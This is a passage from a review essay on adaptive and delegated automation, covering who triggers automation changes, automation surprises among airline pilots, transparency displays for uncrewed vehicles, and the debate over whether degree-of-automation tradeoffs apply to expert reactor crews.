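The number of studies behind each figure is also unclear. Johnson gives a total of 35 but doesn't say how many measured each outcome, and few experiments measure all of them. An average of 0.40 for trust would mean much less if it came from four experiments than from 25. The text gives only rough indications. About half of the studies found better performance, and nearly all of those that used NASA-TLX or something similar found lower workload. Only two tested whether people could still do the task by hand afterwards, with mixed results.

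Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state worked best, followed by event triggers, and that performance triggers were the weakest and least consistent. The stress experiment's results also favor event triggers over performance triggers. But the meta-analysis gives no effect sizes for the three types, so a designer can't tell whether the differences are large enough to matter.

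Workload was lower with variable automation than with static systems. The extra work of managing variable automation, which the framework predicts, must therefore usually be less than the work the automation saves, at least in laboratory tasks.

### When the machine proposes and the operator decides

Designers can let the operator and the machine share the decision. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which each suggests changes in the level of automation for the other to approve. In the most common version, the machine monitors for signs that a change would help and proposes it, but makes the change only if the operator agrees.

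Having the machine propose changes for the operator to approve relieves the operator of noticing when a change is needed, as adaptable automation requires, and prevents the unannounced changes that adaptive automation can make. The operator still has to read and answer each proposal, including the bad ones. If a proposal arrives during an emergency, the overloaded operator may not answer it and would then get no help, just as with ordinary adaptable automation.

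In a US Army experiment run in 2025, Vogl and colleagues compared software that proposed changes in automation with software that made them automatically. Twenty-four army pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, tuning a radio as instructed, keeping a moving circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. The software estimated their workload from which tasks were in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software selected a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the software selected one to return to the pilot.

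With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen changed color to suggest a handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software made the handoff itself, and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse it. Each pilot worked for ten minutes under both arrangements with each of two displays. The figures below are averages across the two displays.

| Average result | Voluntary | Forced |
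|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Perception of current details (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Radio task score (0 to 100) | 69 | 44 |
| Looking time spent on the fuel task while automated | 13% | 26% |

The framework predicts more workload with voluntary handoffs, because the pilot has to consider every suggestion, but the workload ratings didn't differ significantly. A combined index of ten workload measures showed no overall difference either, though it was highest when voluntary handoffs came with an extra panel explaining the automation.

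The pilots also looked at the automated fuel task about half as much when they had agreed to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, although the pilots reported about the same trust in both arrangements. Looking less also meant less supervision work, which may have offset the effort of answering suggestions.

The evidence on predictability only partly supports Vogl and colleagues' recommendation to prefer voluntary handoffs and reserve forced ones for emergencies. With voluntary handoffs, understanding was much better, but perception of details was significantly worse and anticipation was about the same. One question about understanding was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot who had pressed the switch would remember this better, without necessarily knowing more about anything else. One question about anticipation was how long it would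 be until the next workload prompt, which has nothing to do with what the automation will do.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since pilots with forced handoffs lost both the right to be asked and the right to take a task back. A third condition, with automatic changes that the pilot could reverse, would show which loss mattered and would be closer to the adaptive systems that designers are likely to build. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, an older NASA-sponsored study by Montgomery, supports keeping the operator involved. Participants made fewer mode errors when they took part in the transfers that the machine initiated.

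A system can also leave operators free to choose the level of automation, prompt them to choose, or require them to. A further experiment on the simulated process plant compared these options with 60 people. Noise did less harm than expected in all three groups, partly because people chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. Being forced to choose had a marginal advantage. These results are some evidence against the claim that stressed operators can't delegate, although hours of noise leave far more time to react than an ambush does. They also suggest making operators who never change the level reconsider it from time to time, preferably in a quiet moment.

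### Rules that the operator sets in advance

The operator can instead decide before the mission when the machine should change its level of automation. Pilots using the associate systems did this when they authorized particular behaviors while still on the ground. A drone operator might tell the software to take over route approvals whenever more than three messages are waiting, and to hand them back when the queue is empty. During the mission the system behaves like adaptive automation and needs no instructions, but the operator wrote the rule and can see the queue that triggers it.

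This avoids most of both drawbacks if the rule is simple and its trigger visible. A rule based on heart rate works less well, because operators can't watch their own heart rate while flying and wouldn't know when the change was due. A long list of rules is also hard to remember. Johnson suggests, as a design idea rather than a finding, that helping to define the triggers could make operators more willing to accept the changes.

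A rule also can't cover a situation nobody foresaw. Someone then has to judge on the spot whether the operator needs help, and that may not have to be the operator or the machine. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* mentions that a colleague who sees that the operator is overloaded can prompt the change. On a ship's bridge, the person at the next console may notice the overload before the operator does, and can say what they are about to hand over to the machine.

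## Is delegated automation harder to predict, and can displays help?

Operators give detailed instructions, ask to approve plans and set rules in advance largely so that the machine doesn't surprise them. It is hard to know how well this works, because experimenters routinely measure workload but seldom predictability. Those who do measure predictability use several methods, which can give different results.

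### Measuring what an operator expects

The most direct method is to pause the simulation and ask the operator what the machine will do next, but the resulting score needs some care. Suppose a drone that meets other aircraft climbs nine times out of ten and turns the rest of the time. An operator who always answers "climb" will be right 90 percent of the time without knowing how the drone chooses. If a second operator is right 95 percent of the time, their advantage over the fixed guess is

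(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5,

which means that they avoid half of the errors the fixed guess would make. The 95 percent figure shows how often the drone will behave as this operator expects. The 0.5 shows how much they know about the exceptions, which matters more if the turns are the dangerous part.

Asking the question may also change the answer, because it makes the operator think about what the drone might do. Gajos and colleagues worried that measuring predictability explicitly could affect people's performance, so they instead made one software toolbar obviously predictable and another random.

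Situation awareness probes are a broader version of the same method. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley published in 1988, researchers freeze the simulation and ask participants about current details, what they mean and what will happen next. Only the questions about what will happen next are relevant to predictability, and some of those are about the situation rather than the automation.

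Researchers can also collect reports of surprise from interviews, incident records or comments in a simulator. These reports leave out people who had no expectation of what the machine would do or never noticed what it did.

Finally, experimenters can time how long an operator takes to respond to unexpected behavior. Shaw and colleagues did this in the drone experiment where participants reacted fastest when they had both plays and manual control. But a fast reaction doesn't necessarily mean the machine was easier to predict. The operator may have seen the trouble coming, or may have caught it only by monitoring the screen more closely.

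### How rule-following automation surprises trained pilots

Much of what researchers know about automation surprises comes from studying airliners. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarizes several years of simulator studies, surveys and incident reports on cockpit automation. Pilots typically asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which target it pursues, such as a height or a speed. Pilots can select a mode, but the system can also change modes based on their inputs, its internal logic and the conditions it senses.

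In Woods and Sarter's account, an automation surprise begins when a pilot makes a wrong entry or misses a mode change, and from then on has a false idea of what the system will do. Crews generally discover the mistake from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, such as when it flies past the point where it should have started descending or climbs through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then there may be little time left to recover. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* points out that the surprise also creates work, because the crew has to sort it out while still flying.

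Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when automation acts without having just been given directions, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Calling a play gives the machine a direction just before it acts, training can improve users' understanding, and a better display can strengthen the feedback.

Airlines had found another remedy. Training managers mentioned features their pilots didn't use and problems the airline had "handled" with a policy. In Miller and Parasuraman's terms, these airlines gave up some competency to make the aircraft more predictable. The managers also complained that they didn't have enough time to teach the systems. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, which reports a full-mission simulation, Sarter and Woods (2000) likewise insist that poor mode awareness is not simply a problem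 with pilots.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' understanding more directly. They described events in which a properly working system had surprised its crew and asked airline pilots to explain them. They analyzed 178 questionnaires. Every pilot answered the take-off question, and half answered each of the others.

| What the pilot wanted | What the aircraft did | Reason | Pilots who gave only correct explanations |
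|---|---|---|---|
| To join the approach path after a sharp turn | Flew through the path and tried again from the other side | It couldn't turn tightly enough within its limits | 83% |
| To level off at a new, lower altitude during a climb | Kept climbing | It was already capturing the earlier altitude and no longer responding to new entries | 49% |
| To turn away from a hill just after take-off | Climbed straight ahead | It holds the take-off track up to a certain altitude | 48% |
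| To approach a different runway | Stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% |
| To meet altitude restrictions during the descent | Missed them | Its hidden calculations depended on position, height and speed | 21% |

Pilots did best on the event they could imagine happening in manual flight. A pilot flying by hand would also overshoot the approach path after too sharp a turn, but wouldn't become unable to respond to a new altitude, so explaining the altitude event requires knowledge of the software. The last two events also depend on data that pilots can't easily see in the cockpit.

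Neither rank nor flight hours predicted how well a pilot explained the events, even though the captains averaged almost 11,000 hours and the first officers about 2,400. Captains rated the flight management system as slightly more predictable than first officers did. Across all pilots, those who rated it as more predictable gave better explanations, so the ratings contain some information. But long experience seems to make pilots more confident without making them better at explaining what the system does.

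In the questionnaire, pilots explained events they already knew were odd. In the air, they wouldn't know beforehand that something odd would happen, so predicting these events would probably have been harder than explaining them. But some events may not have applied to the aircraft they currently flew, and pilots may understand their own aircraft better.

The results also make it less likely that training can easily reduce the tradeoff. Mauro and colleagues argue that much training teaches procedures but not how the system works. They want pilots to learn four things about every mode: what it controls, which data it uses, which targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. Learning this for every mode on an airliner would take a great deal of study, and the questionnaire doesn't show whether pilots taught this way would be surprised less often.

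### A predictable machine or an accurate one?

Designers sometimes choose between a simple rule that users can follow and a more complicated one that works better. Gajos and colleagues studied this choice with a modified version of Microsoft Word. Twenty-three people had to find and click 60 buttons in each of four rounds. The buttons were always available in their usual menus. An extra toolbar on the far side of the screen also held eight buttons, which changed during the round.

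In two rounds, the toolbar held the eight buttons the participant had used most recently, a rule most participants worked out. In the other two, its contents changed at random. With each method, the experimenters arranged the task so that the toolbar contained the required button either 50 or 70 percent of the time, a percentage they called its accuracy. Participants rated each toolbar on a seven-point scale.

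| Toolbar | Time per round | Predictable | In control | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Recent buttons, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Recent buttons, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 4.4 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Greater accuracy saved about 20 seconds per round, while greater predictability saved no time. When the toolbar contained the button they needed, participants also used it more often if the toolbar was more accurate. Both qualities made people feel more in control, but only accuracy made the toolbar significantly less frustrating. The random toolbar with 70 percent accuracy was faster than the predictable one with 50 percent, and people found it more useful. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use.

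Eye tracking suggests one reason why predictability saved no time. Participants knew the predictable toolbar's rule but got only a little practical help from it, probably because keeping track of eight buttons is more work than glancing across the screen. They looked at the predictable toolbar in vain 34 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the random one. The rate for the predictable toolbar would have been zero if they had remembered the last eight buttons perfectly, and 40 percent, averaged over the two levels of accuracy, if they had looked without any idea of its contents. The eye-tracking figures are rough because they come from only 16 people in a few extra rounds.

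In delegation, then, publishing a machine's rules may not make it predictable in practice. The experiment also gives some support for accepting a less predictable machine if it does the right thing more often. However, participants lost only a glance when the toolbar surprised them, and they could always go to the familiar menu. Ignoring an unexpected turn by a drone would have greater consequences. The toolbar also never acted for the user, so the study provides little evidence about machines that get good results but whose methods matter too. Even for toolbars, Gajos and colleagues concluded that more accuracy cannot fully make up for less predictability, because the two affect different parts of people's satisfaction.

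### Does asking for something make it expected?

Miller argued in *Trust and Delegation* that delegation itself helps people form accurate expectations. A supervisor who calls a play uses terms the subordinate also knows to set a range of acceptable behavior. Anything within that range shouldn't surprise the supervisor, even if they couldn't have predicted exactly what the subordinate would do. If the subordinate does something outside it, the supervisor can check whether the subordinate didn't receive the instruction, understood a term differently, or was unable to carry it out.

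Delegation should also reduce how much information the supervisor has to follow. In Miller's example, an anesthesiologist in charge of several subordinates reviews their plans at the start and then wants only occasional updates. A significant departure from the plan justifies interrupting other work. Without an agreed plan, nobody could tell which events were departures, so the anesthesiologist would have to watch everything.

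The same idea could work with drones. Suppose a drone flies at 30 meters per second, and the software alerts the operator when it is more than 300 meters off its planned route. If the drone turns off its route at a right angle, the alert comes after 10 seconds. If it drifts off at 10 degrees, it moves sideways at only about 5 meters per second, so the alert takes almost a minute. A narrower limit would catch the drift sooner but produce more alerts in gusty weather. The operator doesn't have to watch the map constantly, but accepts a known delay in learning that the drone is off course.

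Such an alert compares the drone's behavior with its plan, not with what the operator intended. If the operator called a short play and the planner chose a route over another unit's guns, the drone can follow that route exactly without triggering an alert.

The airliner that climbed toward the hill shows a further limit. Its pilot had just pressed the button for a turn, whose meaning was clear enough, but the aircraft flew straight on because a background rule took priority. A pilot who has just given a clear order may be even more surprised than one who has given none. A play also lasts much longer than a button press, so an action the software takes 40 minutes into a mission does not immediately follow a direction from the operator, even though the operator did call the play.

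Miller makes an argument but doesn't test whether people predict a machine better after delegating to it. It also isn't obvious that delegating to people should be the standard for predictability. When Mauro and colleagues asked pilots to rate how predictable the parts of an aircraft's operation were, the pilots rated the flight management system lower than the hydraulics or engines, and the crew lowest of all.

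In the Army simulator study by Vogl and colleagues, agreeing to handoffs did not improve pilots' anticipation, but flipping a switch for one task conveys much less than calling a play.

A proper test would need three groups whose drones behave identically. The first group would call plays. The second would see the same plays start at the same moments, with each play's name on the screen, and the third would see only the drones' movements. All three would then predict what the drones do next. If the first two groups did equally well and the third did worse, the benefit would come from the shared vocabulary, and an adaptive system that announced its plays by name could provide it too. We could credit delegation itself only if the people who called the plays predicted better than those who only read the names.

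### Showing what the machine has decided

Transparency means displaying what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Designers often use a model with these three levels that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. A drone's display, for example, might show first that the drone is on its way to photograph the bridge, second that its route follows the ridge because of strong wind along the river, and third that it is predicted to arrive at ten past two with half its fuel.

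Stipulations and displays can both make a drone's route more predictable, but a stipulation does so by restricting the drone's choices. If the operator stipulates the river route, the drone has to take it even when the ridge route would be better. If a display shows that the drone has chosen the ridge, the operator knows just as much about the route, and the drone can still choose freely. Transparency therefore doesn't reduce competency as a rigid instruction can. However, the operator has to spend time reading the display, and it only helps with decisions that the machine has already made or can forecast.

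In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one and was right 80 percent of the time. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle, all of which could change with conditions such as rain. With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the software gave each factor. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor and a chart of how it had calculated the scores. If the software had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a careful participant could find the error by comparing the chart with the map.

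The researchers combined six experiments with this task or a very similar one. On average, participants with high transparency told good advice from bad more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite three reviews in which transparency improved people's use of automation, typically without slowing their decisions or adding workload. So reading the display doesn't have to add work overall. In this task, the chart did arithmetic that participants would otherwise have done in their heads, so it probably saved more effort than reading it took. A display doesn't save effort this way when it explains a decision the operator would not otherwise have made.

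The improvement came entirely from accepting good advice more often. Participants were no better at rejecting bad advice, which operators most need to anticipate, and high transparency made them more inclined to agree with whatever the software recommended. In the first of the two 2025 experiments, participants accepted 92 percent of the good recommendations with high transparency and 88 percent with low. With 80 good recommendations per 100 missions, that is about three more correct decisions. If sending the wrong vehicle on bad advice does four times as much harm as rejecting good advice, a drop of four percentage points in the share of the 20 bad recommendations rejected would cancel the gain.

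A display could also make the machine's errors more predictable by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), some participants saw how confident the software was in each recommendation. This information brought no overall benefit. When the stated confidence was low, participants rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, took longer and reported more workload.

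In the Army study, the transparent version had an extra panel that showed the software's estimate of the pilot's workload and the limits at which it would suggest or make a handoff. The panel also gave pilots some control over how the software decided. The other version had only the automation switches. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and impaired anticipation, and recommended leaving it off by default during demanding flights.

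Their published averages show the opposite. Anticipation scores averaged 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights differed significantly, and both were better with the panel. Pilots rated their workload at 61 out of 100 in both versions. The researchers had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which may have led to a misreading. Understanding of the situation was worse with the panel, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.78 without it.

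The averages are some evidence that a display can help people anticipate what will happen without adding to the workload they report. They are weaker evidence that it helps people predict the automation itself, because not all of the anticipation questions were about the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, because judging whether a recommendation is right is different from predicting what a vehicle will do after it sets off.

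### Choosing how much to see

If displays take time to read, operators might do best to open them only when needed, much as Playbook lets operators add detail only when it matters. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. They reasoned that people who ask for an explanation are more likely to read it carefully. Each participant completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency, and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

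Participants chose high transparency on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, although it appeared immediately and didn't clutter the screen. They differed greatly, and in the second experiment 21 never chose it while 12 always did. In the first, they chose it more often on missions they had rated as harder, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

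Being able to choose did not make participants more accurate than a fixed setting did in either experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who could request explanations did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate.

Participants reported more workload with the choice than without it in the first experiment, but not significantly more in the second. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured workload differently in the two experiments. The choice also worked differently. In the first experiment, participants had to choose before every mission and before they saw the recommendation. In the second, the display stayed at low transparency unless they clicked a button, so anyone who was satisfied with it could ignore the choice.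 A designer who wants to offer more detail without creating more work would do better to use the second arrangement.

The participants were students who were still improving at the task, and experienced operators may be better judges of when to open the chart. But experience may not help operators who open it only for hard missions, because the software can fail to account for rain on a mission that appears easy, and they won't see the missing symbol. The software could open the chart automatically when a plan changes or its data are incomplete, but not when it has left out a factor without detecting the omission. A chart the operator hadn't asked for would also add to what's on the screen at busy moments.

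## Do experts at work show the tradeoffs found in the laboratory?

Many participants in these experiments were students or video gamers who had just learned their task. A reactor operator or an airline pilot has years of practice, works in a crew, and knows the equipment that the automation controls. This experience might reduce the drawbacks of automation, because experts have a better idea of what the machine will do, or increase them, because experts have more skill to lose.

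Researchers have mostly debated whether experts show these tradeoffs as part of a broader question than Miller and Parasuraman's. Christopher Wickens and colleagues proposed that more automation improves routine work and makes it easier, but leaves people worse off when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

### Degree of automation and the 2014 meta-analysis

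The degree of automation combines the level of automation with the stages of work it covers, from gathering information to carrying out an action. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage or takes on a later stage as well. For example, software that recommends a route for a drone has a higher degree than software that only lists possible routes, and software that also flies the drone has a higher degree still. The concept only ranks systems and does not measure how far apart they are. It also can't rank a system that does all the analysis but makes no choices against one that does little analysis but makes some choices.

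The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by results, treating results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

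| Outcome as the degree of automation rose | Experiments | Average tau | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | 0.29 | Better |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |

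All five averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but some are better supported than others. Routine performance improved in most experiments that measured it. Reported workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four, and the overall trend was not statistically significant. Situation awareness got worse in five experiments, showed no change in four and improved in two.

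Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If each step up in automation across three systems brings a significant improvement, tau is 1, whether the improvement is a second or a minute. If only the most automated system is significantly better than the other two, tau is 0.82. If the experiment is too small to detect any difference, tau is 0. The averages therefore show how consistently a pattern appears, but a designer can't use them to work out how much awareness an operator would lose for a given gain in speed.

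The drawbacks seemed greatest when automation went from only gathering or analyzing information to also helping choose an action. Six experiments compared these two kinds of automation, and tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One of the six was the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which wrong advice did harm when the aid ranked options but not when it only listed facts. The −0.90 is uncertain, because the individual results suggest that it comes from just two experiments. If the pattern is real, it matters for delegation, since every play leaves some choices to the planner.

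### Reactor crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that these results apply to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. One tested air traffic controllers and another tested airline pilots. The other two used military personnel whose expertise matched the experimental task only partly or not at all.

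Results from these four experiments look different from the overall averages. More automation improved the pilots' routine performance, had no significant effect on the controllers or one of the military groups, and made the other military group worse. Three of the four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found a significant change. This is weak evidence that the lumberjack effect doesn't apply to experts, because a small experiment can easily miss a real change. But it does mean the evidence for the effect came mostly from students.

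Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect using data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden reactor project in Norway. Licensed crews worked in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant. They carried out procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system.

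In each scenario, the crew tested the valves that relieve excess pressure in the reactor, and one stuck open. The software could not continue, because the conditions for its next step had not been met. The crew was expected to close a second valve that blocks the same pipe. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve matter again, because the plant could lose coolant through it.

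The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The difference in situation awareness across the four conditions was only just significant (p = 0.05), but a test for a steady upward trend gave a stronger result (p = 0.01).

However, according to a presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the operators themselves rated their cooperation with the automation as worse when it did more. They also reported more difficulties from being "out of the loop", meaning that they had lost touch with what the system was doing.

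The presentation describes another procedure experiment from 2002, run with the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. This experiment is weaker evidence about experts because the participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

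In a 2009 study at Halden, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing and found 17 probable cases. After process experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The exploratory study was meant to look for such moments under high automation, not to compare their number with that under low automation.

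### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), gave several reasons for doubting the nuclear result. Their main objection was that the simulated failure was in a valve, while the procedure system worked as designed. The lumberjack effect predicts trouble when the automation itself stops working or gives bad advice. More help from a working system might well make a broken valve easier to handle.

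Jamieson and Skraaning consider this view of failure too narrow. Automation depends on valves, sensors and other equipment, and operators lose its help if any of these break. In this case, the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure. This kind of failure is realistic but relatively mild, because software that stops is easier to notice than software that continues with a wrong step. The experiment therefore does not show how the crews would have coped with bad advice.

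Wickens and colleagues also criticize the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and were scored on whether their ratings agreed with those of experts. An operator could know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. A high score might also reflect general knowledge of the plant more than attention to what had just happened.

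Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the criticism was unfair, because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself used indirect signs of poor awareness, such as following an aid's wrong advice. Their complaint about double standards is reasonable, but it doesn't make the importance ratings a better measure. Still, the ratings probably reflected something about the scenarios, because general plant knowledge alone can't easily explain why the same operators scored higher with more automation.

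Another problem is that only eight crews took part. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference only if the average difference were large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. In their response, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which they calculated raised the statistical power to 94 percent. They still found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). Power depends on the effect size that researchers assume, so they could still have missed a small effect, but a large one now seems unlikely.

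Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another. Even so, crews varied considerably in how soon they closed the blocking valve, and some never solved the problem.

Two objections are harder to answer. First, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews gained anything from automation. Second, the operators' ratings, the most direct measure of being out of the loop, agreed with the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning caution that operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. That is possible, but people can also notice that they are losing track of a system before their performance suffers.

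The experiment is good evidence against treating the lumberjack effect as a rule for every workplace, but it is not enough to show that experts avoid the effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex, real work is an open question, and point out that aviation accident and incident reports often list loss of awareness as a possible cause. But accident reports don't cover flights on which the crew lost track of the automation and recovered, or never lost track of it.

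### Awareness of the plant and predictability of the machine

This dispute is only indirectly relevant to Miller and Parasuraman's claim, which is about competency. A higher degree of automation does not necessarily increase competency. In the nuclear experiment, licensed crews could already carry out the procedures by hand, so the experiment could not test whether more competency adds workload or unpredictability.

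It is more relevant to the prediction that handing over more decisions, with competency unchanged, reduces workload but makes the machine less predictable. The crews' workload did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against the predicted drop in workload. But the ratings covered the whole job, and the effort of dealing with a stuck valve and a reactor shutdown may have hidden any reduction from the procedure system.

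The second half remains untested, because situation awareness differs from predictability. A crew may know that a valve is stuck and pressure is falling, but not whether the software will repeat the last step, skip it or wait.

The crew's awareness and the automation's predictability are still related. If the software reacts to pressure, a crew that has lost track of the pressure will probably not foresee what the software does. Worse awareness is therefore some evidence that the automation has become less predictable. Better awareness is weaker evidence of greater predictability, because the crew also has to know the software's rules.

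To measure awareness, the 2014 meta-analysis combined direct questions about the situation with indirect signs of poor awareness, including failure to anticipate what the automation would do. The average tau of −0.29 may therefore contain some evidence about unpredictability, but nobody can separate that evidence without going back to the individual experiments.

The nuclear result may also transfer poorly to plays. A procedure system follows a written sequence of steps that crews can read and practice. Like a shared convention, this sequence makes the system predictable even when it does most of the work. Playbook's planner has no written sequence to follow, and its choices depend on which aircraft are available. If experts handle automated procedures well because they know the procedures, they would not have the same advantage with this planner.

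### More recent studies

Recent experiments with professionals have mostly not tested these tradeoffs. Vogl and colleagues tested expert army pilots, but varied who decided on a handoff rather than how much the automation could do. The tasks were also generic desktop ones, so the pilots' years of flying may not have helped much.

The 2025 study *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* examines the same kind of system as Jamieson and Skraaning. It tests how the level of automation in an emergency procedure affects workload and trust, neither of which measures unpredictability. The researchers assessed workload with NASA-TLX, other questionnaires, a secondary task and physiological measurements, a much fuller set than most earlier experiments used.

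Driving is an intermediate case because drivers have long experience of the task but usually little training in supervising automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload in some studies and a workload similar to that of manual driving in others. As in the reactor simulator, automating part of an experienced person's task does not reliably reduce the workload they report.

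### Is the amount of automation the wrong variable?

Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that results are inconsistent because the degree of automation describes real work poorly. They describe an attempt to check experts' classification of six nuclear scenarios from a 1998 experiment as having high or low automation. The plant had many automatic devices, such as controllers that regulate temperature and protections that prevent dangerous values. The researchers tried measuring how often these devices acted, how long they were active, and how often operators took over from them manually. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

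People who work with automation have met the same difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on several airlines that defined a simple scale of automation levels for their pilots. Pilots can use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which did not fit on the scale. The airlines eventually let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

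Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and colleagues (2011) raised a more fundamental objection in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They argued that levels of autonomy are an inadequate basis for designing human-machine teams because they largely neglect interdependence, the ways in which team members rely on one another. A level describes how a designer has divided the work, but not what the drone's operator and software need from each other to do it together.

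In a later article, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich proposed analyzing these dependencies instead of choosing a level. Their method, Coactive Design, developed with Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, involves checking whether people and machines can observe, predict and direct one another. Johnson (2016) suggests using the same three relationships to work out what information people and machines have to share.

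Two drones that both choose and fly their own routes have the same degree of automation. But if one shows its planned turn ten seconds ahead and lets the operator cancel it, while the other turns without warning, the operator can observe, predict and direct the first much better. The designer also has to consider what the drone's software needs. It may have to receive data on which airspace the operator has just closed, request decisions, and allow for slow replies when the operator is busy.

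This could explain why more automation improved awareness in some experiments and reduced it in others, since the systems may have differed in how much they showed. Onnasch and colleagues looked for an effect of display design in their 18 experiments and found none, but they were reluctant to conclude that displays make no difference because they had so few experiments to compare.

The critique treats predictability as something to examine in its own right, which helps to identify what is missing from the studies of degree of automation. It also fits Playbook quite well, because calling a play directs the machine and the shared vocabulary should make the machine easier to predict. But Johnson and colleagues treat predictability as a requirement that designers should build in, whereas Miller and Parasuraman expect it to take operators' attention. An analysis of interdependence can show which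 links a design needs, but someone still has to measure how much work it takes to use them.

The National Academies committee defended levels of automation in 2022. It acknowledged critics who consider them unscientific, limited to fixed divisions of work, and based on the false idea that people and machines are interchangeable. The committee held that two 2018 articles, by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, had refuted these claims. On this view, levels give precise meaning to vague terms such as "semi-autonomous", let researchers study the effects of automation systematically, can change during a task, and describe a choice every designer must make.

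The last point is persuasive, because a designer who has made a drone observable, predictable and directable must still decide whether it waits for approval before it turns. The claim that levels of automation can predict human performance is less convincing. Endsley chaired the committee, so its report is not an independent judgment of the 2018 articles. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that Kaber had conceded that the predictions were imprecise. The committee treated the two approaches as compatible, and listed Johnson and colleagues' work among several promising ways to analyze how people and machines can support each other.

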